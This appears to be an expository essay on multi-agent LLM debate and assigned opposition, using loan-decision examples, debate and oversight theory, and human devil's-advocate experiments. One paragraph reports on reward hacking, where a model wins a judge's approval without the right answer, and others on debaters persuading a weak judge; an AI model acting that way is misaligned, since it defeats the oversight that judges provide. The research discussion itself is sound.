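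Noise is the part of the error that averaging does reduce. If each agent's noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the correlation between the two agents' noise is *r*, then a pair with equal and opposite offsets has a mean squared error of

*β*² + *σ*²(1 + *r*)/2

The second term is the variance of the average of the two noises, (*σ*² + *σ*² + 2*rσ*²)/4. The table uses *β* = −0.08 and *σ* = 0.06. Its last column is the root mean squared error.

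| Estimate | From shared error | From noise | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral agent | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| Balanced pair, *r* = 0.8 | 0.0064 | 0.0032 | 0.0096 | 0.098 |
| Balanced pair, *r* = 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0018 | 0.0082 | 0.091 |
| Balanced pair, *r* = 0.8, shared error halved | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.0048 | 0.070 |

Making the agents completely independent removes much less error than halving the mistake they share. The formula is the same for two neutral agents because balanced offsets cancel out. Opposition therefore improves on two neutral agents only if it changes *β* or *r*. It might lower *β* if the risk agent finds the lost customer in its search, and it might lower *r* if the two roles lead the agents to misread different passages.

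Opposition can also increase error, because the two offsets won't cancel exactly on every loan. If their average varies from loan to loan with a standard deviation of 0.04, that variation adds 0.0016 to the mean squared error. At *r* = 0.8, this raises the pair's error to 0.0112, which is higher than that of one neutral agent.

### Disagreement and effective voters

Designers often defend teams of agents on the grounds that diverse opinions cancel one another's errors. The mathematics behind this is an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995 for groups of neural networks. For any set of estimates,

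squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

The last term measures diversity and can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error. In the loan example, the agents' squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.0324, which average 0.0164. Each agent is 0.10 away from the pair's average, so the diversity is 0.0100. Subtracting it leaves 0.0064, the square of the shared error.

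The role offsets created the error that diversity seems to have removed, which is more than half of the total. Two neutral agents would have reached the same result with an average squared error of 0.0064 and no diversity. Balanced offsets of size *δ* add *δ*² to both the agents' average squared error and their diversity, so the combined error does not change. Disagreement between a risk agent and a reward agent is therefore not evidence that the pair is correcting any error.

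Role prompts can produce some variety. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) compares a uniform panel of copies of one model with a panel whose members were told to be careful, critical or concise and had different randomness settings. On 262 hard mathematics problems, at least one agent's first answer was right 69.97% of the time in the varied panel, against 67.81% in the uniform one. But this didn't lead to better decisions. The varied panel's majority answer was right at most 63.74% of the time during the debate, while the uniform panel's reached 67.94%. As the varied agents converged, some right answers disappeared altogether.

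The correlation *r* also determines how much a larger group can help. The noise in an average of *n* agents has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, compared with *σ*²/*n* if the agents were independent. The group therefore reduces noise as well as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent agents would. This is its number of effective independent voters. At *r* = 0.8, two agents count as 1.11 and six as 1.20, and no number of agents can count as more than 1.25.

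A tester who looks at many loans will usually measure the correlation between the agents' total errors, which include the shared part. If the shared error varies around zero with a typical size of 0.08, that correlation is (0.0064 + 0.8 × 0.0036)/0.0100, or 0.93, and the two agents count as only 1.04 independent agents. If their noise were independent, they would still count as only 1.22. The formula is exact when the agents' numbers are averaged, but only a rough guide when they cast yes-or-no votes.

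### Consensus debate as a fair game

Averaging leaves out what the agents say to each other. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a simple model of what talking adds in a consensus debate. Each agent has units of belief spread over the possible answers, and it picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to the units on that answer. It then reads the answers of its neighbours (the agents it can see, including itself) and, for each one, adds a unit of belief to that answer.

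Suppose an agent has *A* units in total, a belief of *p* in the correct answer, and *N* neighbours whose average belief in that answer is *m*. On average, *Nm* of the answers it reads will be correct. Its expected belief after the round is therefore

(*Ap* + *Nm*) / (*A* + *N*)

If *m* = *p*, this equals *p*. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. For example, suppose an agent with 6 of its 10 units on the correct answer reads five answers. If all five are right, its belief in the correct answer rises from 0.60 to 0.73, and if all are wrong, it falls to 0.40. On average three are right, which leaves the belief at 9/15, or 0.60. A single debate may help or hurt, but the gains and losses balance over many debates.

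The result depends on the neighbours' average belief being equal to the agent's own. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another, because they add the same units in every round, and for an agent that reads only its own answers. It can fail when agents see only some of the others. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, three identical agents form a line, each starts with 1 of its 2 units on the correct answer, and only an agent at one end answers correctly. Their beliefs become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent's neighbours now average 0.38, below its own 0.40, so its belief will tend to fall. The condition can fail in the same way in a ring of four agents.

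The condition also fails when agents start with different beliefs, as a risk agent and a reward agent would. For that case, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that if all the agents read one another and have equal totals of belief, their average belief is a martingale even though the individual beliefs aren't. Suppose the correct answer is to refuse a loan, the risk agent starts with 8 of its 10 units of belief on refusing, the reward agent starts with 2 of 10, and both may change their minds. After one round, their expected beliefs in refusing are 9/12 and 3/12, which are closer together but still average 0.50.

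Debate improves on this only if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an idealised version in which an agent that reaches the correct answer keeps it. On formal logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, but self-debate training is meant to teach models to favour right answers in a similar way. Weighting answers by the agents' stated confidence could also favour right answers if that confidence is well calibrated.

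Voting, by contrast, does become more accurate with more agents in this model. Five independent agents that are each right with probability 0.60 produce a correct majority 68% of the time. When there are several options, a large enough vote will find the correct one if agents are more likely to choose it than any other. If they are most likely to choose a wrong answer, a larger vote makes the mistake more certain. Choi and colleagues compared debate and voting using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The debate column shows the best average among nine combinations of layout and number of rounds.

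| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote's lead over debate comes largely from arithmetic and school mathematics. On medical questions, Qwen's best debate scored 81.6% and the vote 79.4%. When the agents had different professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate again did slightly better than voting on medical questions but worse on school mathematics. On most question sets, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as expected under the martingale model, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. The martingale model is therefore a reasonable first approximation, though some real debates lower accuracy.

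The comparison between debate and voting also depends on how researchers extract the final answer from a model's text. With an extraction method from earlier work, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their answers in a standard format, voting won by 94% to 89%. Some of the gains in older debate experiments may therefore come from formatting.

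Two opposed agents can't settle a decision by voting, so any gain must come from the content of their arguments and a judge able to use it.

### Echo chambers

Counting answers leaves out the agent's own reading of the question. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, modelled how the two compete. In their account, a language model infers an underlying concept from the question and the other agents' messages, then writes its answer on that basis. The weight it gives to a concept *θ* is proportional to

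P(*θ*) × P(question | *θ*) × P(message 1 | *θ*) × … × P(message *n* | *θ*)

Suppose a loan file can be read as showing either that a firm has lost its main customer or that it is sound. The file and the agent's prior belief together favour the first reading, which is correct, by 4 to 1. Each message from a peer that calls the firm sound is 1.5 times as likely under the wrong reading as under the correct one. One such message cuts the odds to 2.7 to 1. Four reverse them, since 1.5⁴ is 5.1, which is more than 4, and after ten the wrong reading leads by 14 to 1. Multiplying the odds this way counts the ten messages as separate evidence, even if they come from ten copies of a model that all made the same mistake.

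Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows, a single concept comes to determine the next answer, however strongly the question favours another. They also prove that when the agents are identical, the chance that another round changes the favoured concept shrinks to zero as the number of agents grows. Both results are limits for large groups. A risk and reward pair has only two agents, with opposing instructions, so these theorems don't show that it will become an echo chamber.

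Their theorem on shared misconceptions is more relevant to a pair of opposed agents. A model has a misconception about a concept if, on more than half of the tasks that come from that concept, it rates some wrong concept as a better explanation. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy of the debate. If the risk agent and the reward agent are copies, they share every misconception. The risk agent will still argue against the loan, but it may attack the firm's management and never mention the missing customer.

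The problem also occurs outside quiz questions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports collective bias in debates over investment recommendations. It explains the bias with spin models, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align.

Estornell and Liu tried three remedies: keeping the most varied messages, keeping those closest to the question, and having a model list the errors in each message and rewrite it. On school-level exam questions, a single GPT-3.5 agent scored 73%, ordinary debate among six copies scored 74%, and debate with all three remedies scored 79%. Some of the remedies made results worse when used alone. The third is closest to what a risk agent should do, because it looks for specific mistakes instead of arguing against whatever the other side wants.

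### Advocates before a judge

The best-known theoretical case for assigning sides is the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. As *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a proposer gives an answer and defends it, a responder argues for the opposite answer, and they take turns until a judge rules on the whole exchange. Under the judge's rule, the proposer must always be able to win if its answer is correct, and must be unable to beat a good enough responder if it isn't.

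A simple case shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose a firm claims that its 1,024 invoices add up to 5 million, and the judge has time to check only one of them. The proposer must state a total for each half of the pile. If the claim is false, at least one of these totals must be wrong, and the responder points to a wrong one. The proposer then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds one invoice is left, and the judge sees that its amount differs from what the proposer claimed.

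*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives the general result in terms of computational complexity. With optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time (its work grows only moderately as questions get longer) can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if doing so takes an enormous amount of time.

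The argument assumes optimal debaters, which is demanding because the responder has to know which half contains the error. If both agents misread the same invoice, they reach the same false total, and a responder that has to object can only guess which half to dispute. The chance that the judge ends up with the misread invoice is then 1 in 1,024. If the invoice is missing from the pile, no series of objections will lead the judge to it. The argument also needs a judge who can follow the exchange. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that this depends on who is judging.

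Later theory also addresses obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning with a flaw that neither side can locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a newer version of the debate game that should avoid this problem. That version works only if small changes in a calculation's input probabilities don't much affect its result. A loan decision near the cut-off doesn't meet this condition, because a change from 0.19 to 0.21 reverses it.

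Economists have a different argument for partisans, based on effort. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why courts and other institutions rely on two people arguing opposite sides when one neutral investigator could look into both. They answered that an employer often can't observe how hard an investigator works, and so can base rewards only on the decision that follows.

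In a simplified numerical example, a bank is reviewing a firm's credit limit. It raises the limit if there is only good news, cuts it if there is only bad news, and leaves it unchanged if there is neither or both. Searching for either kind of news costs the investigator 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Suppose the bank pays one neutral investigator a fee whenever the limit changes. One search gives a 0.30 chance of earning the fee. Searching for both kinds gives only a 0.42 chance, because the limit stays the same if both are found. The second search adds 0.12, so the fee must be at least 8.3 to make it worthwhile. At that fee, the bank pays 3.5 on average for work that costs 2.

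Now suppose the bank hires two advocates and pays one when the limit rises and the other when it falls. Searching raises each advocate's chance of earning the fee by 0.21, so a fee of 4.8 is enough to make them search, and the bank pays 2 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no fee of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to search for evidence on both sides, because the investigator would do better to stop after one search than to risk finding evidence that cancels the first result.

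### Two copies with the same file

Neither argument carries over easily to two copies of a model that read the same documents. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates solve a problem of hidden effort, but a language model doesn't need a fee to look for bad news. The designer can tell one agent to run both searches, then check the log to confirm that it did. Their argument becomes relevant again if developers train the agents with rewards that depend on the judge's verdict, because a neutral agent might then learn to stop searching early.

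A weaker version of the argument may still hold without any training. An agent instructed to find bad news might keep looking after a neutral agent had found enough to decide. If the debaters can search the web, as most of those in Lee and colleagues' credit system can, opposed searches could bring in new facts and reduce the shared error. Agents that can only reread a fixed file can at most draw attention to what it already contains.

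Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for what debate adds when two models know different things. The formula represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a space and scores answers by how far they point in the desired direction. If the better model can reach a score of *K* by itself, and the other model's private knowledge is worth *η*, then debate adds

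√(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*

With *K* = 0.8, private knowledge worth 0.1 adds only 0.006, while private knowledge worth 0.6 adds 0.2. Models with identical training data have no private knowledge in this sense, so debate between them adds nothing to what one model could achieve by checking its own answers. This result assumes that each method finds the best answer available to it. It also applies only to what models learned in training, so it doesn't cover two copies that have read different documents.

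Young also shows that too strong an incentive to win can destroy the benefit. Suppose the best answer needs a contribution from each side and scores 10, while the score is 6 if both sides guard their positions. If an agent earns a bonus of more than 4 for guarding its position, the first speaker will do so, the second will follow, and the score will be 6. A loan decision can be like this, because the reward agent may know how large the gain would be and the risk agent may know how likely it is.

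*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested how well a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as skeptic, advocate and domain expert, could judge whether a set of evidence supported a claim. Ji distinguishes debate that adds new evidence or inferences from debate that only "recalibrates", meaning that the agents demand more or less support before they accept a claim. The results looked more like recalibration. On one set of claims, the panel accepted 18 percentage points more of the supported claims than a single agent did, and did about as well on the unsupported ones. On another, it rejected 10.7 points more of the unsupported claims but also 6.7 points more of the supported ones. In the bank's terms, the debate came closer to moving the cut-off than to improving the estimate.

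The single agent was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so debate may not have caused these gaps. Ji's other test avoids that weakness by changing only the role prompts. The panel got 49 of 120 claims wrong under every version of the prompts Ji tried. The agents' errors were also strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert, as one would expect if the roles changed the agents' slants but not their shared errors.

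Copies of the same model can still find each other's errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which one model plays both sides of a debate about mathematics problems, with different prompts for each side and private reasoning that the opponent and the judge can't see. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Reward hacking here means winning the judge's approval without giving the right answer. Debate likely reduces it because models are often better at finding faults in an answer than at producing a correct one, as Estornell and Liu note, so a copy can catch an error that it might have made itself. This helps with reasoning errors that can be found by inspection, but not with errors that arise because both copies lack the relevant facts.

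*When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking, before relying on a critic, whether the critic classifies cases more accurately than the judge does alone. On the code and logic problems in that work, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals barely changed the judge's accuracy. If this holds for lending, one sound objection from the risk agent would help more than several rounds of argument.

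### Learning from a judge's verdicts

The debate game assumes that the debaters know which arguments the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues drop this assumption. Their debaters face a series of questions and see the judge's verdict after each debate, but never the true answers. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

One of their examples shows why persistent opposition can be valuable. The same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and each time the proposer gives an answer and shows one of two documents. The judge reaches the correct verdict if shown the right document, whatever the responder argues, but sides with the responder if shown the wrong one. If the responder just echoes the proposer, there is a one-in-four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the wrong document, wins, and repeats the mistake forever. If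 the responder always objects, the proposer wins only with the right answer and the right document, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

In another example, debaters do better by cooperating. One familiar question recurs, and the judge always answers it correctly. Every other question is new and has the correct answer "no", but the judge will say "yes" if the proposer shows the wrong one of two documents and the responder argues for "yes". Cooperating debaters can answer "no" to every new question and learn the answer to the familiar one after at most one mistake. Opposed debaters can get half their answers wrong, even if each minimises its worst-case regret, meaning the losses it could have avoided.

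Lechner and colleagues' theorem shows only that an incentive to win doesn't guarantee learning in cases like this, although they describe learning as impossible for opposed debaters. The proposer has to guess which document to show for each new question, so in the worst case it loses half the debates whatever it does. The proposer that gets half of its answers wrong ignores past verdicts and answers the familiar question at random, but by this worst-case standard it is no worse than any other. A proposer that remembered the verdicts would meet the same standard and learn the familiar answer at once. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, share the concern about incentives, since what persuades a judge isn't always true.

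Errors by the judge can do far more damage, even when the debaters cooperate. Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can't avoid with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct a case with 4*d* documents, where either none matters or exactly one proves that the answer is "yes". The debaters can show two documents per round, so they need 2*d* rounds to show them all. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no", they make *d* mistakes in those rounds.

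If the judge overlooks the decisive document the first *k* times it appears, the debaters can't rule out any document until they have shown it more than *k* times, and the expected number of mistakes rises to about *dk*. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 5, that is about 50 mistakes instead of 10. A learner that saw the true answer every time except *k* times would do much better, with mistakes exceeding *k* by an amount that grows only with the square root of *k*. Lechner and colleagues also give a method, based on a vote among 4*k* copies of the learner, that keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16*dk* for any such set of possible judges, which is at most about 16 times the number in this example for the same *d* and *k*.

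These are worst cases, in which the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm. A bank is also better off than the debaters in this model, because it eventually finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans. But if the judge is another copy of the debaters' model, it may overlook the same document every time, in which case showing it again won't help.

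## Experiments with devil's advocates among people

The Catholic Church introduced a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood and abolished the post in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). When the Church considered Mother Teresa, it invited a real critic instead, the writer Christopher Hitchens. Psychologists and management researchers have since tested whether an appointed opponent works as well as a sincere one, and whether either leads to better decisions.

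### Groups that plan a company's strategy

Most of the group experiments compare three procedures. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose an alternative. In a consensus group, the members talk until they agree. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry are almost the same for a loan decision, since the only alternative to lending is refusing.

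Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in a 1986 laboratory study. Groups that used either of the first two methods made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry groups identified the best assumptions. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decisions. This matters in a company, where the people who lose the argument often have to carry out the plan.

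Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, then asked whether the groups had made good use of their members. The groups with built-in conflict did significantly better than their average member, but the consensus groups did not. This is a modest standard, since averaging members' numerical estimates does at least as well as the average member without discussion. The result therefore counts against consensus as much as it supports conflict.

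Later experiments gave mixed results on which form of conflict is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. This time devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though those groups took longer to finish their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business simulation. Dialectical inquiry put the simulated companies in a better long-term position than either alternative, and participants also liked it best, contrary to the earlier finding on satisfaction. With 25 groups or so per experiment, some of these reversals could easily be due to chance.

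An opposed pair of agents is more usefully compared with what this literature calls the expert approach, in which managers decide from a single analysis by their staff. A bank that relies on one neutral agent is in roughly the same position. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found devil's advocacy more effective than the expert approach. Some of these experiments involved no live argument. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read about a company and received the expert analysis, the devil's advocate's critique or the dialectical version in writing or on videotape. A loan officer who reads a report by two language models is in much the same situation.

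This is reasonable evidence that a critique helps people write a better plan, but neither it nor the ratings of the credit debate's reports shows much about estimates.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, had long doubted that an appointed critic could replace a real one. She and her colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2001, which Spirituality & Health describes in detail.

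The first experiment concerned a personal injury case. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them, communicated by computer and tried to agree on compensation, choosing from eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The messages they seemed to receive from one another were scripted. In one version, all the others agreed with the participant. In another, one member sincerely argued for high compensation. In a third, that member made exactly the same arguments, but as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

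People who faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. People who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position than those who faced the sincere dissenter. After hearing the opposing case, they seemed to be persuading themselves that they had been right.

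In the other experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition, either as a sincere dissenter or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the position they argued, knew that the advocate agreed with it, or knew nothing about the advocate's views. Only the sincere dissenter significantly improved the number or quality of the solutions, and what the group knew about the advocate's views made no difference.

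Nemeth thinks people engage differently with a role-player's arguments because they can't change the role-player's mind. Nemeth makes the same point in an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Sincere dissent is also evidence, which may explain part of the difference. If a colleague who has read the same loan file honestly expects a default, that is a reason to doubt one's own reading, whereas an appointed critic would have objected to any loan. But the advocate whom everyone knew to believe the argument did no better than the others, so something about the assignment itself also seems to have weakened the dissent's effect.

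These results don't really contradict the planning experiments. Nemeth's scripts kept the arguments identical, which isolated the effect of sincerity but also prevented the advocate from finding anything new. A critic who examines a real plan may find a mistake in it, and the mistake is there whether or not the critic is sincere. The experiments also measured different outcomes. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, neither of which shows whether a decision was accurate.

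Assigned and sincere dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. They first asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three that either agreed or disagreed. Some groups appointed a devil's advocate and others talked freely. This tendency fell in groups that both disagreed initially and had an advocate. The role may work by giving people permission to press a disagreement that already exists, which would make it much less useful in groups that agree.

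### Reasons against one's own answer

Some of the best-known experiments have no opponent and instead ask one person to supply the opposing case. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had volunteers answer general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and state the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer they chose was right. The volunteers answered some questions normally and others while writing down reasons. In the table, overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers.

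| Reasons written down | People analysed | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 55 | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason for and one against | 68 | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

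Listing reasons both for and against an answer raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.9% and lowered the average stated probability from 72.0% to 69.7%. Listing only supporting reasons had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. Listing a single contrary reason significantly improved calibration, although the fall in overconfidence was not significant.

In the last row, which is the closest to an opposed pair, giving one reason on each side produced no significant improvement. Koriat and colleagues also found no significant improvement in a further group of 44 people who wrote both reasons before choosing an answer. They noticed that when people wrote both, the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one. Two separate agents could avoid this if the risk agent wrote its case before seeing the reward agent's. The problem could return in Lee and colleagues' credit debate,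 because the pessimists write their case after the optimists.

Koriat and colleagues also asked people to rate how strong each reason was. Confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer and at 0.00 with that of the reasons against it. Writing contrary reasons apparently made people less confident in general, but not especially so when those reasons were strong. A judge that behaved like this would become a little more cautious about every loan after reading the risk agent's case, but would still fail to pick out the bad ones.

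*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that other researchers had trouble reproducing the original improvement, citing attempts from 1982 and 1992. Sieck and colleagues had more success with a different method. After choosing an answer, people saw the question again with only one of the two options, imagined that they had never seen the other, and gave the probability that the option shown was true. They then did the same for the other option. Confidence and overconfidence both fell in two experiments. Sieck and colleagues think people normally fix on the more familiar option and explain to themselves why it is right, so they never properly consider the alternative. Their remedy is to evaluate each option separately, which differs from arguing for it.

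*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a related method on people with strong views. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) explains that confirmation bias might arise because people lack the motivation to be fair or because they lack a method for it. The 1984 paper's two experiments had 150 participants in all, and one used supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who tend to accept evidence for their own side and find fault with the rest. Telling people to be fair and unbiased helped less than telling them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way.

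That question could be included in a judge's prompt. If the reward agent treats rising search traffic as a good sign, the judge can check whether falling traffic would have counted as a bad one. This tests the agent's reasoning without requiring an opposing advocate.

The method has also failed with practising lawyers. *Insightful or wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010) asked lawyers to predict whether they would achieve their goals in a case. Those who first gave reasons why they might fall short were no better calibrated. The method did help students in bargaining experiments. Spamann (2024) describes studies in which students randomly assigned to one side of a legal dispute overestimated the strength of that side's case, which led negotiations to break down. In a 1997 experiment, writing down the weaknesses of their own case beforehand removed both problems. The students had held their positions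 for minutes and played parties rather than advocates, so it isn't surprising that the method helped them more than it helped practising lawyers.

### Averaging two estimates from one person

People who think of reasons why their estimate might be wrong can also use them to make a second estimate, then average the two. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, call this dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Later, 50 of the students assumed that their first date was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether it was too early or too late, and gave another date. The other 51 just guessed again.

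Averaging the two dates reduced the error by 4.1% with the opposing instructions and by 0.3% without them. Averaging with a different person's date reduced it by 7.1%. The gains differed because the two dates did not fall on opposite sides of the truth equally often, and their errors partly cancelled when they did. This happened 7.9% of the time when people guessed again, 13.6% when they followed the opposing instructions and 17.6% when the second date came from another person. Herzog and Hertwig assume that someone who answers the same question twice draws on roughly the same knowledge, so the systematic error repeats and only the random error changes.

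White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, showed that the advantage of the opposing instructions depends on how the gain is calculated. People who were only asked to guess again repeated their original date 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for people given the opposing instructions. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the gain on each question and taken each person's median, so a repeated date counted as a gain of zero. Because some dates improved, some got worse and a fifth stayed the same, the median was zero for 29 of the 51 people. White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging the two guesses. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, with effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.39 standard deviations.

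In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accept that the advantage depends on the measure, but see no reason to prefer one that ignores people's reluctance to change their answers. Both sides agree that averaging helps, but this experiment does not prove that deliberate opposition adds anything.

Larger experiments have since shown when it is likely to help. The average beats the original estimate only if the new estimate moves toward the truth and doesn't overshoot it by more than three times the original error. Suppose an agent estimates a default probability of 0.18. If the true probability is 0.24, any pessimistic estimate between 0.18 and 0.42 improves the average. But if it is 0.17, the new estimate has to fall between 0.14 and 0.18 to help. A pessimist's estimate of 0.26 would then raise the average to 0.22, and the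 bank would turn away a profitable borrower.

So opposition should help most where the original estimate is poor. In *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, van de Calseyde and Efendić (2020) asked people to make a second estimate from the viewpoint of someone they often disagree with, and tested this method on 6,425 adults. A reanalysis of their data found no improvement. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reconciles the two results with three further experiments on 2,884 people, in which the method improved accuracy on difficult questions and hurt it on easy ones.

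van de Calseyde and Efendić also found that it works much worse when the true answer is near either end of the scale. Many loans are like that. If the true default probability is 0.02, a risk agent with an offset of 0.08 argues for 0.10, but the reward agent can't go below zero. Their average is 0.05, more than twice the true figure.

Asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low can also be harmful. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine experiments with 8,465 people, some of whom answered this question before guessing again. The others only had to give a different answer. They guessed quantities such as the percentage of survey respondents who preferred politics to sports, the results of basketball games and share prices. Deciding on a direction made people more likely to follow a low guess with a lower one, or a high guess with a higher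 one. For most questions, this reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses, and sometimes it made the average worse than the first guess. It helped only when the correct answer was extreme.

A prompted risk agent doesn't even make that choice, so if a neutral estimate would be too high as often as too low, its instructions would push the estimate in the wrong direction half the time.

### Conditions that prompted copies meet

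People in a group usually know different things. When each member holds a clue that the group needs to find the best option, researchers call it a hidden profile, and *Uncovering hidden profiles* notes that teams often fail to share such clues. For example, one analyst might know that a firm has lost its main customer, and another that its cash will last only two months without that customer. Two copies of a model that read the same file have no separate clues to share. They are more like Herzog and Hertwig's students who guessed again and made the same systematic error each time. The copies' random errors may also be too similar for averaging to help. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, people estimated how many asterisks they had seen on a screen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, averaging one person's estimates no longer helped because they varied too little,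 but averaging different people's estimates still did.

Separate searches could supply some of the missing clues, but sincere dissent is harder to arrange because the risk agent objects on instruction. The bank could come closer to Greitemeyer and colleagues' groups by asking several different models for neutral risk estimates, then assigning the case against the loan to one that had estimated a high risk. If all the estimates were low, that would also be useful information for the bank.

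Language models have an advantage in the task that worked best for Koriat and colleagues, which was to list every reason on both sides. People find contrary reasons hard to produce. Of the 66 volunteers who had to write only reasons against their answers, 11 wrote mostly or entirely reasons in favour. A model will list as many objections as the prompt requires, and it won't resent its colleagues afterwards. But it will also list that many for a sound loan, so the judge can learn very little from the number of objections.

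Nemeth's experiments apply most directly where a person makes the final decision. A loan officer who already favours an applicant may become more certain after reading the report if they know that the agent that wrote the pessimistic half was told to be pessimistic.

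## Experiments with risk-seeking and risk-averse models

Telling one copy of a model to be bold and another to be cautious gives each a new slant in addition to any slant they already share. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how models treat risk without an assigned role, how much a role changes this, and what decisions a bold agent and a cautious one reach together.

### Slant before any role

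Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models from eight companies. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, new businesses, health habits and similar matters, with no stated success rates and no known outcomes. Each model estimated the probability of the good outcome, *s*⁺, and separately the probability of the bad outcome, *s*⁻, both from 0 to 100. The two should add up to 100. The score for each scenario is

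skew = *s*⁺ − (100 − *s*⁻)

In one example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and, when asked separately, a 20% chance of failing it. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the skew is 72 − 80, or −8. Cho and Koshiyama call 14 of the 16 models optimistic because their average skew over all the scenarios was positive, from +4.2 to +16.6. They call the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic.

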